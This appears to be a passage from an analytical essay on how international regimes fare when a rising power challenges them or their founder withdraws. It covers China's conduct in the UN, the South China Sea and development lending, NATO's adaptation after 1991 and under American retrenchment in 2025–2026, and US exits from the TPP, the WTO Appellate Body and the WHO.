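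China is challenging the human rights regime from inside. It won by lobbying and voting, which the rules allow, but it also wants to change the purpose of those rules. *China's approach to global governance* (2026), from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, describes China's idea of rights as collective and state-centred, with no international role for individual rights or civil society. Krasner would call adopting this idea a change of regime, because the norms would be new even if the Council and its procedures stayed the same.

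### The South China Sea

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. The convention gives coastal states rights to the fish, oil and gas within 200 nautical miles of their shores. China also claims historic rights across most of the South China Sea, inside a "nine-dash line" that runs close to its neighbours' coasts. The Philippines brought a case in 2013, and in July 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled unanimously that the convention left no legal basis for those historic rights. It also ruled that none of the Spratly Islands was large enough to create a 200-mile zone, and that China had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and damaged coral reefs.

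China refused to take part in the case and called the award null and void. It had opted out of compulsory rulings on sea boundaries in 2006 and argued that the case was really about boundaries and sovereignty. The tribunal disagreed, and its decision was binding under the convention. By then China had built about 3,200 acres of artificial land in the Spratlys, and its coast guard has since used water cannon against Philippine supply boats.

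China's refusal to accept the tribunal's ruling in favour of the Philippines is the plainest challenge in its record. It fits the judgement in The National Interest's *How China Sees World Order* that China is especially likely to reject rules on security issues close to its borders. Other great powers have done similar things. The United States rejected a ruling of the International Court of Justice in favour of Nicaragua in 1986, and it has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. China's refusal is therefore stronger evidence that courts bind strong states weakly than that China is especially hostile to the post-war order. Even so, the Philippines still cannot safely use waters that the tribunal said were its own.

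### Development lending

The World Bank has lent China more than $60 billion since 1981. Around 2016, China became rich enough for the Bank to start discussing an end to the loans, but the lending continued. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent called the planned phase-out of loans to China and Poland an "important milestone", IANS reported. China will remain a shareholder and already contributes to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, making the move from borrower to contributor that the Bank's founders hoped for.

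Chinese state banks have lent more than $1 trillion to developing countries since 2000, mostly outside any shared rules. China has not joined the Paris Club, where established creditor governments agree on common terms for countries that cannot repay. Its absence caused long delays in debt relief. Zambia defaulted in November 2020, but its government creditors did not agree on terms until June 2023. Zambia owed them $6.3 billion, including about $4.1 billion on loans from one Chinese state bank. The IMF could not pay out its own loan until the creditors had promised relief, so China's position outside the Paris Club also gave it leverage over the Fund's programme.

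China eventually negotiated alongside the Paris Club under a framework the G20 set up in 2020. Its lending has weakened the old creditors' rules but has not displaced the World Bank, from which China kept borrowing. The challenge is partial and probably unplanned, since the Chinese banks were mainly looking for customers and for work for Chinese builders.

### China as a founder

In September 2025 President Xi Jinping announced a Global Governance Initiative based on sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, a "people-centered approach" and practical action. China's State Council Information Office claims the support of nearly 160 countries and international organisations, more than 60 of which have joined a "Group of Friends". In its white paper, the office proposes to improve the existing system and rejects replacing it, so the initiative's stated aim is reform.

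But supporting the initiative commits a government to very little, and China has not offered much either. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) finds no major new financial commitments in the white paper and contrasts this with the United States, which paid for the Marshall Plan and underwrote the institutions it founded.

China has also begun founding organisations. An International Organization for Mediation opened in Hong Kong in October 2025 after 33 countries signed its convention. A more ambitious project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. On 9 November 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was "taking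 the lead" in ratifying the agreement and put the number of founding members at 38. He also spoke of getting the organisation into "physical operation", which implies that it had not yet started work.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes how WAICO is meant to work. Any state can apply to join, and any member can leave with a year's notice. A Council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting, and two-thirds of members must attend. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 votes would be enough for a decision at a meeting of that size. A two-thirds majority could therefore overrule China, whereas in the AIIB China can block major decisions alone.

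This apparent self-binding may constrain China very little. WAICO's listed functions are to match suppliers of AI with users, train people, coordinate standards, encourage open-source work and cooperate with other bodies. None involves inspecting members or limiting the AI they build. China will also have influence that doesn't depend on votes, because it hosts the organisation and has much of the technology that poorer members want. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

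It is unclear whether WAICO is a rival to any existing institution. China Economic Review describes it as an attempt to shape rules outside the UN system. But its agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. The UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met the same month and cannot make binding rules. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* compares WAICO with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of principles that the OECD adopted in 2019. In 2024, before WAICO was created, the European Union adopted its AI Act and the Council of Europe concluded a convention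 on AI and human rights. But Magliveras thinks WAICO is aimed mainly at Asian and African states, so China may want it more to reach countries outside these rules than to displace them.

### What China does when the United States leaves

In its 2026 white paper, China's State Council Information Office complained that "a certain major power" had left international organisations, stopped funding others and paralysed the WTO's dispute system. American withdrawals let China present itself as the true champion of multilateralism, as the Swedish Institute of International Affairs observes, and China can do so just by staying in the organisations.

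China has pledged far less money to the World Health Organization than the United States used to give. After President Donald Trump ordered the American withdrawal, which took effect in January 2026, China pledged $500 million over five years. The United States had given about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, more than six times as much per year.

China has been quicker to compete for offices and influence. It wants the city of Xiamen to host the secretariat of a new treaty on life in the high seas. The American government welcomed a competing bid from Chile and Belgium. Guo replied at the Foreign Ministry's press conference on November 25, 2026 that the United States had "no say" because it belonged neither to that treaty nor to the Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose tribunal China had defied ten years earlier.

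China has also been willing to deal with Washington outside the UN. In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration on a wide range of global issues. At the Foreign Ministry's press conference on November 23, a reporter asked whether regular meetings of the three might weaken existing organisations. Guo did not answer directly, but said that China regards all countries as equal and seeks no sphere of influence. One summit proves little, but regular meetings would look more like the Concert of Europe than like the UN-centred system that China says it wants.

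### Which explanation fits?

The table compares China's conduct with the conditions that the bargaining and domestic accounts emphasise. The ratings of outside options and threats are rough judgements.

| Area | China's outside option | Threat to Party rule or territorial claims | China's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Poor: it needs foreign markets | Small | Joined, with evasion |
| UN budget and Security Council | Poor: no other body offers a veto | Small | Joined, seeking more say |
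| Human rights | Good: it can ignore criticism | Large | Challenges the norms from inside |
| South China Sea | Good: it has the strongest local forces | Large | Challenges the ruling |
| Development lending | Good: it has its own banks | Small | Joined the Bank, avoided creditors' rules |

The two accounts predict the same thing in the first four areas, so we cannot use those areas to choose between them. Development lending favours Kastner and colleagues, because China stayed outside while its own banks gave it an alternative, even though agreeing on debt relief with other creditors would hardly have endangered the Party. But this is one case, and it is easy to call an outside option good after seeing a government use it. Doshi's account explains the first two areas less well. A state set on displacing the order would have little reason to accept rulings against itself or fund a fifth of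 the UN budget, unless it was postponing its challenge.

Johnston describes the overall pattern best, though he explains less of it. China has kept the parts of the post-1945 order that give it markets, status or a veto, and resisted those that would limit its rule at home or its claims at sea. Regimes whose founder is being overtaken may therefore survive unevenly. It seems to help to give a rising power a valuable place early, as the UN did when it gave China a permanent Security Council seat in 1945, long before China could have demanded one. A court ruling without force behind it does not seem to be enough to restrain a rising power that is already the strongest state in the area.

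A founder's reaction to a rising power may endanger a regime as much as the rising power's ambitions do. Weiss and Wallace argue that China's success inside the liberal order has shaken the American domestic consensus for preserving it. The trade regime integrated China much as the regime's supporters had hoped, and many Americans turned against the regime partly for that reason. If the United States stops funding the regimes it founded, China's record suggests that it would keep its seat in them and take more of the senior posts, but leave much of the funding to others.

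## Why did NATO outlive its enemy, and can it outlive American leadership?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, NATO lost the enemy that had brought its members together, while its founder, the United States, became more dominant than ever. Now Russia is again fighting a large war in Europe, and the United States is withdrawing forces and telling its allies to take charge of their own defence. NATO survived the loss of its enemy with American support, which it has never had to do without.

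### The prediction of collapse

Realists often describe an alliance as a group of states that combine their armies against a common enemy, which leaves it without a purpose once the enemy is gone. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1990 that fear of the Soviet Union held NATO together, and that without it the United States would probably leave Europe and the alliance might then fall apart. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the time, wrote in 1993 that NATO might have years left, but not many.

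The number of American troops in Europe fell from 325,000 to 100,000 during the 1990s, but NATO took on new tasks. It had never fought during the Cold War, but it bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 and Serbia in 1999. It also began to admit former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, and has grown from 16 members in 1991 to 32.

### Which assets can serve a new purpose?

Keohane had argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, thought this explanation incomplete, because every existing institution has that advantage and many close anyway. The explanation can also become circular if we treat an institution's survival as proof that it was worth keeping. She therefore asked what else states could do with the rules and procedures they already had.

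Economists call an asset specific if it works well for one purpose or relationship and badly for others. In her example, American naval bases in the western Pacific are specific because they cannot move, while aircraft carriers are more general because they can sail to the next problem. She divided NATO's Cold War assets into three kinds:

- **Assets against one threat.** NATO kept large forces at high readiness near the border between the two Germanies, and its nuclear strategy threatened to escalate any Soviet invasion.
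- **Assets for managing mistrust among members.** These included multinational commands, joint defence planning and civilian control of armed forces. West Germany, for example, agreed when it joined in 1955 not to create a general staff of its own, which made its rearmament easier for its neighbours to accept.
- **General assets.** Members consulted in the North Atlantic Council, planned operations at a shared military headquarters called SHAPE, and used common technical standards.

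An alliance whose assets are useful only against one threat should dissolve when that threat disappears. But if the alliance also has ways to manage mistrust among its members and general procedures for making and carrying out decisions, the members can adapt it with modest effort.

Many of the general assets were mundane. Under NATO's "silence procedure", for instance, the secretary-general's office sends every government a proposal that goes ahead unless one of them objects. Governments dislike being the one to object, so these proposals tend to pass.

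### What Wallander predicted and found

Wallander drew three predictions from her theory and listed the evidence that would have been inconsistent with each.

| Prediction | Evidence against it | What happened by 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO sheds the assets it built against the Soviet army | It survives by turning those assets to new problems | It cut its short-range nuclear forces by 80 per cent and moved away from defending a fixed front |
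| Members turn general assets to new problems | They cannot make those assets work there | They ran peacekeeping in Bosnia and Kosovo through NATO's command |
| Changes build on the old ways of managing mistrust | The changes have other origins | NATO spread joint planning and civilian control to Central and Eastern Europe |

NATO adapted slowly. When war broke out in Bosnia in 1992, it had planned and trained only to repel an attack on its own members, and its armed forces were reluctant to do anything else. Their attitude changed partly through the Partnership for Peace, a programme of joint exercises with non-members that began in 1994. Fuel hoses and nozzles had to fit together for the exercises to work, so NATO had to share specifications it had kept secret from many of the same countries for forty years. Some of these partners were then ready to serve alongside NATO troops in Bosnia.

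The evidence supports all three predictions, but much of it comes from interviews with fifteen American officials and one analyst, most of whom had worked on the policies they were explaining. It is also hard to classify an asset without knowing how things turned out. NATO created its integrated command after the Korean War began, mainly to fight the Soviet army. But Wallander counts it as a general asset, and the officials who confirmed this had already seen it work in Bosnia. A stricter test would have classified NATO's assets in 1989 and then compared those classifications with what happened.

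### The Warsaw Pact and SEATO

Wallander studied only NATO, and recognised that a single survivor cannot show why other institutions fail. Two alliances that closed offer a rough comparison.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union did. The Pact had many general assets, including a joint command, regular exercises and mostly Soviet equipment, which made its forces more standardised than NATO's. But it had done little to ease its members' mistrust of the Soviet Union. A Soviet officer always commanded it, and in 1968 its forces invaded Czechoslovakia, a member. General assets make cooperation easier but do not make states want to cooperate, and by 1991 the governments in Prague, Warsaw and Budapest did not want to find the Pact a new purpose.

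The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) had much less to adapt than NATO. The United States and seven other countries founded it in 1954 to resist communism in the region. It had a headquarters in Bangkok and held exercises, but had no standing forces or integrated command. Britain and France would not fight in Vietnam, and Pakistan left in the early 1970s. After communist forces won in Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos in 1975, the remaining members wound the organisation down and closed it in 1977.

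SEATO had few institutional assets, so its end fits Wallander's theory. But it fits equally well with the view that an alliance lasts as long as its strongest member wants it, because the United States had little desire to defend the region after Vietnam. The Warsaw Pact is a more useful comparison because it had the institutional machinery and still collapsed once its leader could no longer hold it together by force.

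### Did NATO last because Washington wanted it?

A simpler explanation is that the United States wanted to keep NATO and was strong enough to do so. Waltz later defended his theory this way, arguing that NATO survived because it helped Washington keep its influence over European policy.

Wallander replied that if American wishes had decided which institutions survived, only those Washington favoured should have flourished. Yet the European Union, to which the United States was "at best indifferent", grew in the 1990s, as did the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), which received little American support. She also pointed out that American officials relied on what NATO already had. They could not have created an integrated command in the middle of the Bosnian war, and without one they might not have tried to act at all.

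The reply shows that European institutions could grow without American backing, but it does not show that NATO could have done so. The European Union had no army to command, and the OSCE specialised in mediation and human rights. Wallander also gives the United States a large role in her own history. Her interviewees agreed that inertia and American leadership kept NATO going until about 1993, before it had adapted much. One of them estimated that the United States Air Force made up 85 per cent of the Kosovo mission.

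The two explanations are compatible. The United States wanted to remain a power in Europe, and doing so through NATO was easier than through any new body. Wallander accepted that American priorities may have been necessary for the mission in Bosnia, though not sufficient. The 1990s can't show what NATO's members would have done with its assets if Washington had lost interest.

### American retrenchment in 2025 and 2026

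NATO's members pledged at their June 2025 summit in The Hague to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core military needs and 1.5 per cent for related spending such as infrastructure. Cole, Simonet and Späth (2026) report in *The 2026 NATO Summit in Ankara (7-8 July 2026)* that European members and Canada spent $574 billion on defence in 2025, a fifth more than the year before in real terms. Every member reached the older target of 2 per cent, and three had already reached 3.5 per cent.

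In February 2026 the Pentagon presented a plan it called "NATO 3.0". Europe would take primary responsibility for its own conventional defence, and the United States would continue to lead the alliance. European governments hoped to agree on a timetable, so that American forces would leave only as European ones became ready.

The war the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 made that harder. *At the NATO Summit, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling* (Fix and Terkhorn, 2026) reports that Spain refused to let American forces use its airspace or jointly operated bases, Italy raised legal objections, and Britain hesitated before agreeing to help. The Trump administration announced that about 5,000 troops would leave Germany within a year and cancelled the deployment of a long-range missile battalion. Press reports suggested that it would also cut the fighters it assigned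 to NATO by a third and the strategic bombers by half.

On 18 June the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the refusals "shameful" and announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. Kubota, Gramer and colleagues (2026) report in *Hegseth Prepared a Bombshell Plan to Cut Troops in Europe* that he had planned to announce more cuts, but that the proposal was dropped after Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, and other senior officials saw it. ABC News' *NATO chief downplays US military cutbacks as top commander makes backup plans* (2026) reports that NATO's top commander was meanwhile making backup plans.

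The Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July went more smoothly than many Europeans had feared. In its declaration, NATO (2026) reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to collective defence and announced more than $50 billion of new procurement. It also said that European members and Canada were "assuming greater responsibility" for defence, but it set no timetable for the transfer. President Trump spoke of "love" and "unity" at the end, though ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) notes that he avoided a direct question about whether the United States would help allies under attack.

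The review at first seemed likely to produce much larger withdrawals. In August, Stewart (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6* that officials were preparing at least four sets of options. In September, Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) cited an NBC report that some of these options would remove between a third and a half of the roughly 80,000 US troops in Europe.

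By mid-November, allies expected to lose only about 5,000 US troops, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). US officials were pleased with the rise in European spending and had realised how much they depended on European bases to fight in the Middle East. Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, concluded that "the US is in Europe because it benefits the US".

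Wallander's theory helps explain this. She listed the network of bases in Europe among NATO's general assets because it could support operations well beyond the defence of Germany. Washington built the bases against an enemy that no longer exists, but it is now finding that it would still lose something by leaving. The prospect of that loss can restrain a founder even without a treaty obligation. But it gives the United States a reason to keep the bases, and not necessarily to defend the countries around them.

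Congress added a weaker restraint in 2025, when it barred the Pentagon from reducing the force below 76,000 without first consulting allies and assessing the risks. A cut of 5,000 would take the total slightly below that floor. But the law applied only to money for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, and the administration could argue that its review had already met both conditions. The Democrats' victory in the November elections may constrain the administration more, since they will control spending.

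Hegseth was due to give Trump his recommendations on 1 December, and by 5 December Trump had not announced a decision. On 26 November, Trump (2026) posted a joint statement with NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, that covered Ukraine, Iran and arms production but did not mention troop numbers. When Rubio met NATO's foreign ministers on 2 December, the main dispute was over Russia. Euronews' *Rubio meets NATO ministers amid deepening divisions over Russia* (2026) reports that allies disagreed about Polish calls to shoot down Russian missiles before they entered NATO airspace.

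### What would Europe have to replace?

Published estimates of the cost differ because they cover different things. In May 2025 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research body in London, estimated that replacing the American conventional forces committed to Europe would cost about $1 trillion over 25 years. That is $40 billion a year, or about 7 per cent of what European members and Canada spent on defence in 2025. Earlier that year, the research institutes Bruegel and Kiel had estimated that Europe would need the equivalent of 300,000 more troops and about €250 billion a year in extra spending to deter Russia by itself. This would raise Europe's defence spending to roughly the 3.5 per cent of GDP that NATO later adopted as its target.

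Time may be a bigger problem than money. In March 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the main European military powers were considering a five-to-ten-year handover. According to Reuters, Pentagon officials told European diplomats in December that they wanted Europe to take over most conventional tasks by 2027.

ICDS, an Estonian research centre, reports that European members and Canada have already filled almost 90 per cent of the air-defence gap that reassigned American units left in NATO's plans. Three other functions will be harder to replace.

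| Function | What the United States provides | European substitutes | Published costs and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear guarantee | A stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, with perhaps 100 bombs in Europe | About 290 French and 225 British warheads | France has budgeted over €50 billion for its own force in 2024–30 |
| Satellites and early warning | Detection of missile launches and much of NATO's intelligence | A Franco-German early-warning project, up to ten radar aircraft and five surveillance drones | Germany plans to spend €35 billion on military space by 2030 |
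| Command | The supreme commander and many senior staff | European officers in more of the senior posts | Cheap in money, but with no agreed date |

The table lists the costs of national programmes, none of which would provide a full replacement. France and Britain agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces, but France does not take part in NATO's nuclear planning, and Britain depends on the United States to supply and maintain its missiles.

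A simple example shows why American nuclear protection is hard to replace. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if nobody responds and loses 190 if the United States does. If it sees a probability *p* of an American response, its expected gain from attacking is 10(1 − *p*) − 190*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 5 per cent. If Europe alone could inflict a loss of only 30, that threshold would rise to 25 per cent. An American promise that many people doubt may therefore still deter Russia, while a European promise would have to be more believable because it threatens a smaller loss. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, remarked that 5 per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent.

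Command is mostly a political problem. NATO's supreme commander has always been an American, who also heads the American forces in Europe. The alliance decides by consensus, so the United States could stay in NATO, decline to fight and still prevent the others from using its headquarters. ICDS argues that European members need to be able to act through NATO without an American veto when the United States cannot or will not take part. If they can't, they will have to build a second command outside NATO and will lose much of the advantage of keeping the alliance.

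### Why 1991 is a poor guide

When the Soviet collapse removed NATO's main threat, its founder, the United States, was still willing and able to lead. An American withdrawal would remove that leadership while the alliance still faced a threat, so NATO's survival after the Soviet collapse does not show that it would also survive without American leadership.

Some of the assets that helped NATO adapt in the 1990s would also leave with the United States. Wallander noted that European members had chosen not to build large navies or fleets of transport aircraft because they expected the Americans to supply them. NATO's command could plan a mission in Kosovo but needed American aircraft to carry out most of it. Even the assets for managing mistrust among members may have depended on an American presence, since Britain and France had insisted on one when they agreed to let West Germany rearm.

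European governments have a stronger reason to keep NATO now than they did in 1991, because Russia threatens some of them directly. This improves NATO's chances of survival, but it will also make that survival harder to interpret. If NATO continues under European leadership, fear of Russia might explain its survival just as well as the quality of its institutions.

NATO could also survive in form only, keeping its headquarters, treaty and meetings while its members stopped believing that the others would fight for them. In a May 2026 poll of 15 European countries, commissioned by the European Council on Foreign Relations and cited by Cole and colleagues, only 11 per cent of respondents considered the United States an ally, compared with 22 per cent in November 2024. Public opinion does not decide whether an army will move, and Russia may judge the danger differently. But governments that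 share these doubts have reason to make other defence arrangements, even if they never leave NATO.

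## What happens when the founder turns against its own regime?

NATO's members are preparing for the United States to leave, though it may never do so. The United States has already turned against trade and health regimes it helped to found, although it still has the world's largest economy at market exchange rates.

Theories of why regimes last mostly concern a founder that weakens but still wants its regime. Keohane, for example, gave little attention to the possibility that a founder would use its remaining power to stop others from cooperating.

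A hostile founder can do more harm by staying than by leaving. In the earlier example of a public good that costs 100 a year, the founder receives benefits of 75 and two other states receive 60 and 45. If the founder leaves, the other two still receive 105 between them, just enough to justify paying the full cost themselves. But if the founder stays and blocks decisions, so that the good is worth 10 per cent less, they receive only 94.5 and will stop paying for it.

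### A Pacific trade pact without the United States

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement among twelve countries that produced 40 per cent of world output (Council on Foreign Relations, *What's Next for the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)?*). It grew out of a 2005 pact among Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, but the United States had the most influence on the final text. The twelve signed it in February 2016 after almost six years of talks. Congress never took it up, and President Trump withdrew the American signature in January 2017, according to *TPP Origins and Outcomes* (2018).

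The Trans-Pacific Partnership could not take effect after the United States withdrew, because it required ratification by countries that produced 85 per cent of the group's combined GDP, and the United States alone produced about 60 per cent. The other eleven countries therefore wrote a new agreement, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which needed only six ratifications (Congressional Research Service, 2018). It entered into force on 30 December 2018, less than two years after the American withdrawal.

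The eleven remaining TPP members left two-thirds of the chapters unchanged. They suspended or altered 22 provisions, many of them American priorities, according to CSIS's *From TPP to CPTPP*. These included longer protection for copyright and new medicines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TPP Countries Sign New CPTPP Agreement without U.S. Participation*, the United States would need every member's agreement to restore the suspended provisions if it returned.

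Britain signed the CPTPP in 2023, and since 1 September 2026 the agreement has applied between Britain and all eleven earlier members. The twelve economies produced £12.9 trillion in 2025, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *UK secures full access to £13 trillion CPTPP trading bloc* (2026), or about 14 per cent of world output. On 27 November 2026 the members agreed to open accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026) reports that they also set up a temporary support office in Japan and a platform for cooperating against economic coercion.

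Some applicants to the CPTPP have hesitated. Costa Rica finished its negotiations in May 2026 and then halted its entry, according to La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan*. MercoPress' *Uruguay will not announce its CPTPP accession this year* (2026) reports that Uruguay's foreign minister ruled out announcing accession before the end of the year. China and Taiwan applied in September 2021 and are still waiting for talks to begin.

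The CPTPP shows that other states can finish a project that its most powerful sponsor has abandoned. It is weaker evidence about whether a working regime can survive such a loss, because the TPP had never been in force and nobody yet depended on it. Continuing without the sponsor is also easier in trade than in defence or health, because countries such as Japan and Vietnam gain from cutting tariffs on each other's goods whether or not the United States does the same. The members still lost the better access to the American market that had attracted many of them to the TPP.

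### The WTO's empty court

When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking the rules, a panel hears the case. Until 2019 the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, a court of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. Their ruling became binding unless every member, including the winner, rejected it. The United States could not veto a ruling against itself, so accepting this system was one of the most demanding commitments it had made.

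The United States could veto appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body because they required consensus. Since 2017 it has blocked every replacement, under presidents of both parties, and since 11 December 2019 the court has had too few judges to hear an appeal. A group of 130 members regularly asks to fill the seats. The United States refused for the 98th time on 23 June 2026 (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*), and the total has since passed 100.

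Japan's economy ministry, METI, lists five American complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body: that it missed its 90-day deadline, let judges serve beyond their terms, answered questions it did not need to answer, reviewed members' domestic laws, and treated its own past reports as precedent. These are objections to a court that had become more independent than the United States thought it had agreed to.

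A panel's ruling is not binding while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now avoid the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. By April 2025 governments had done this with 32 rulings, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*. In January 2026, in a case brought by China, a panel ruled that some American tax credits for clean energy unlawfully favoured domestic products. The United States also appealed, on 24 February, at the same meeting where it blocked the appointment of judges for the 95th time, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

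In March 2020, 16 WTO members, including the European Union, began organising a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement grew to include 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, Japan and Britain belong, but the United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea do not.

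The MPIA applies only to disputes in which both sides have joined it, so it covers less of world trade than its participants' 60.4 per cent share. If participants traded as readily with outsiders as with one another, about 36 per cent of world trade (0.604 squared) would be between two participants.

The MPIA decided only two appeals in its first five years or so. In December 2022 arbitrators ruled mostly against Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe. Colombia later told the WTO that it had removed the elements that broke the rules, according to the SUFE Academic Newsletter's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled largely for the European Union against Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. The low number does not necessarily mean the MPIA has failed, since a government that knows its appeal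 will be heard has no reason to file one just to escape a ruling. But the MPIA cannot give the other members back a court that could bind the United States.

### A smaller World Health Organization

Unlike the WTO, which lost a function, the World Health Organization (WHO) lost money. After Trump announced the American exit in January 2025, the WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Members also raised their compulsory fees by 20 per cent, which should bring in $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. That would replace about a seventh of the roughly $650 million a year that the United States had been giving. The fees and China's pledge together would replace less than a third.

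In November 2025 the WHO was still $1 billion short of its reduced budget, as Free Malaysia Today's *WHO says still needs another US$1bil for next budget* (2025) reports. It had planned to merge 76 departments into 34 and cut staff costs by a quarter, according to The Star's *World Health Organization scales back work after funding cuts* (2025). The organisation had 9,473 staff before the cuts. That number had fallen by 9.4 per cent by December 2025 and was due to be down by nearly a quarter by mid-2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *Operational Risks Amidst WHO Cuts*.

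Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* reports that the poorest countries warned at the May 2026 assembly against losing the WHO's technical help. The organisation and its rules have survived, but it can do less of the work it was founded for. Richer members could have afforded to replace the $650 million in American money, which is tiny beside their national budgets, but each had reason to wait for the others to pay.

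### Sixty-six withdrawals at once

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 more international bodies, 31 inside the United Nations and 35 outside it (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). They included the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, UN Women, the UN Population Fund and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The State Department called the 66 bodies redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests (American Society of International Law [ASIL], 2026).

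The figure of 66 makes the withdrawal order look larger than it was. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them were on the list, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* Most of the non-UN bodies were forums, coalitions, funds or programmes. Some of the UN bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states. According to IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026), the order defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding.

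The American share of these bodies' funding varied widely. The United States was responsible for about 22 per cent of the climate convention's core budget, and Bloomberg Philanthropies had promised a year earlier to cover that contribution. The UN Population Fund had already lost its American funding in 2025, so the order mainly confirmed an earlier cut. Many of the other effects will take longer to appear. A country that gives notice to leave the climate convention remains a party for another year, and the separate American exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, takes effect only on 31 December 2026.

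### What usually happens when states leave

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas searched news reports and archives for every exit from an international organisation since 1914. They found 387 withdrawals up to 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, and no recent increase. Governments carried out about one in ten of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left later returned. The United States has twice left UNESCO and returned, and is now leaving for the third time.

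States were more likely to leave if their preferences had diverged from other members' or their relative power was declining. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict exits. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute the link with decline to bargaining, because a declining state has more leverage now than it will later and may threaten to leave while the threat is still effective. Ikenberry also expects decline but concludes nearly the opposite, that a leader should use its strength to lock in the rules. Both responses are rational. A declining founder should try to entrench the rules if it likes them and reopen them if it has come to dislike them.

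When one state leaves an international organisation, others do not usually follow, but they are more likely to if the state is powerful. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017. UNIDO had already survived the exit of the United States in 1996, which removed a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and reorganised, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money.

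*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) analyses 485 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and estimates how an organisation's risk of dying changed in the year after a member announced that it was leaving. The table converts the paper's coefficients into multiples of the normal risk.

| Who left | Risk of death | 95% range |
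|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| A founding member | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 |
| An economically powerful member | Almost zero | Not meaningful |

A regime was more likely to end after a founding member left, though the size of this effect is uncertain. Other members' exits had no clear effect. Some founders probably left because the regime was already in trouble. Founders left the International Tin Council, for example, shortly before it failed to keep tin prices up.

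The near-zero estimate for powerful states is less reassuring than it looks, because it covers only the year after such a state announced its exit. It suggests that hardly any organisation died in that year, but five of the 51 that lost a powerful member eventually died. Still, the United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and all of them survived.

These results are hard to apply to the present cases. The study counts every original member as a founder, so Mauritania's exit from a small African organisation counts as much as an American exit from the WHO. The United States was both a founder and the most powerful member of the WHO, and the estimates for those two kinds of member point in opposite directions. The study also measures only whether an organisation dies, so a WHO with a quarter fewer staff counts as having survived. The damage to the WTO's court does not appear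 in such data because the United States never left the WTO.

### What held the founder back?

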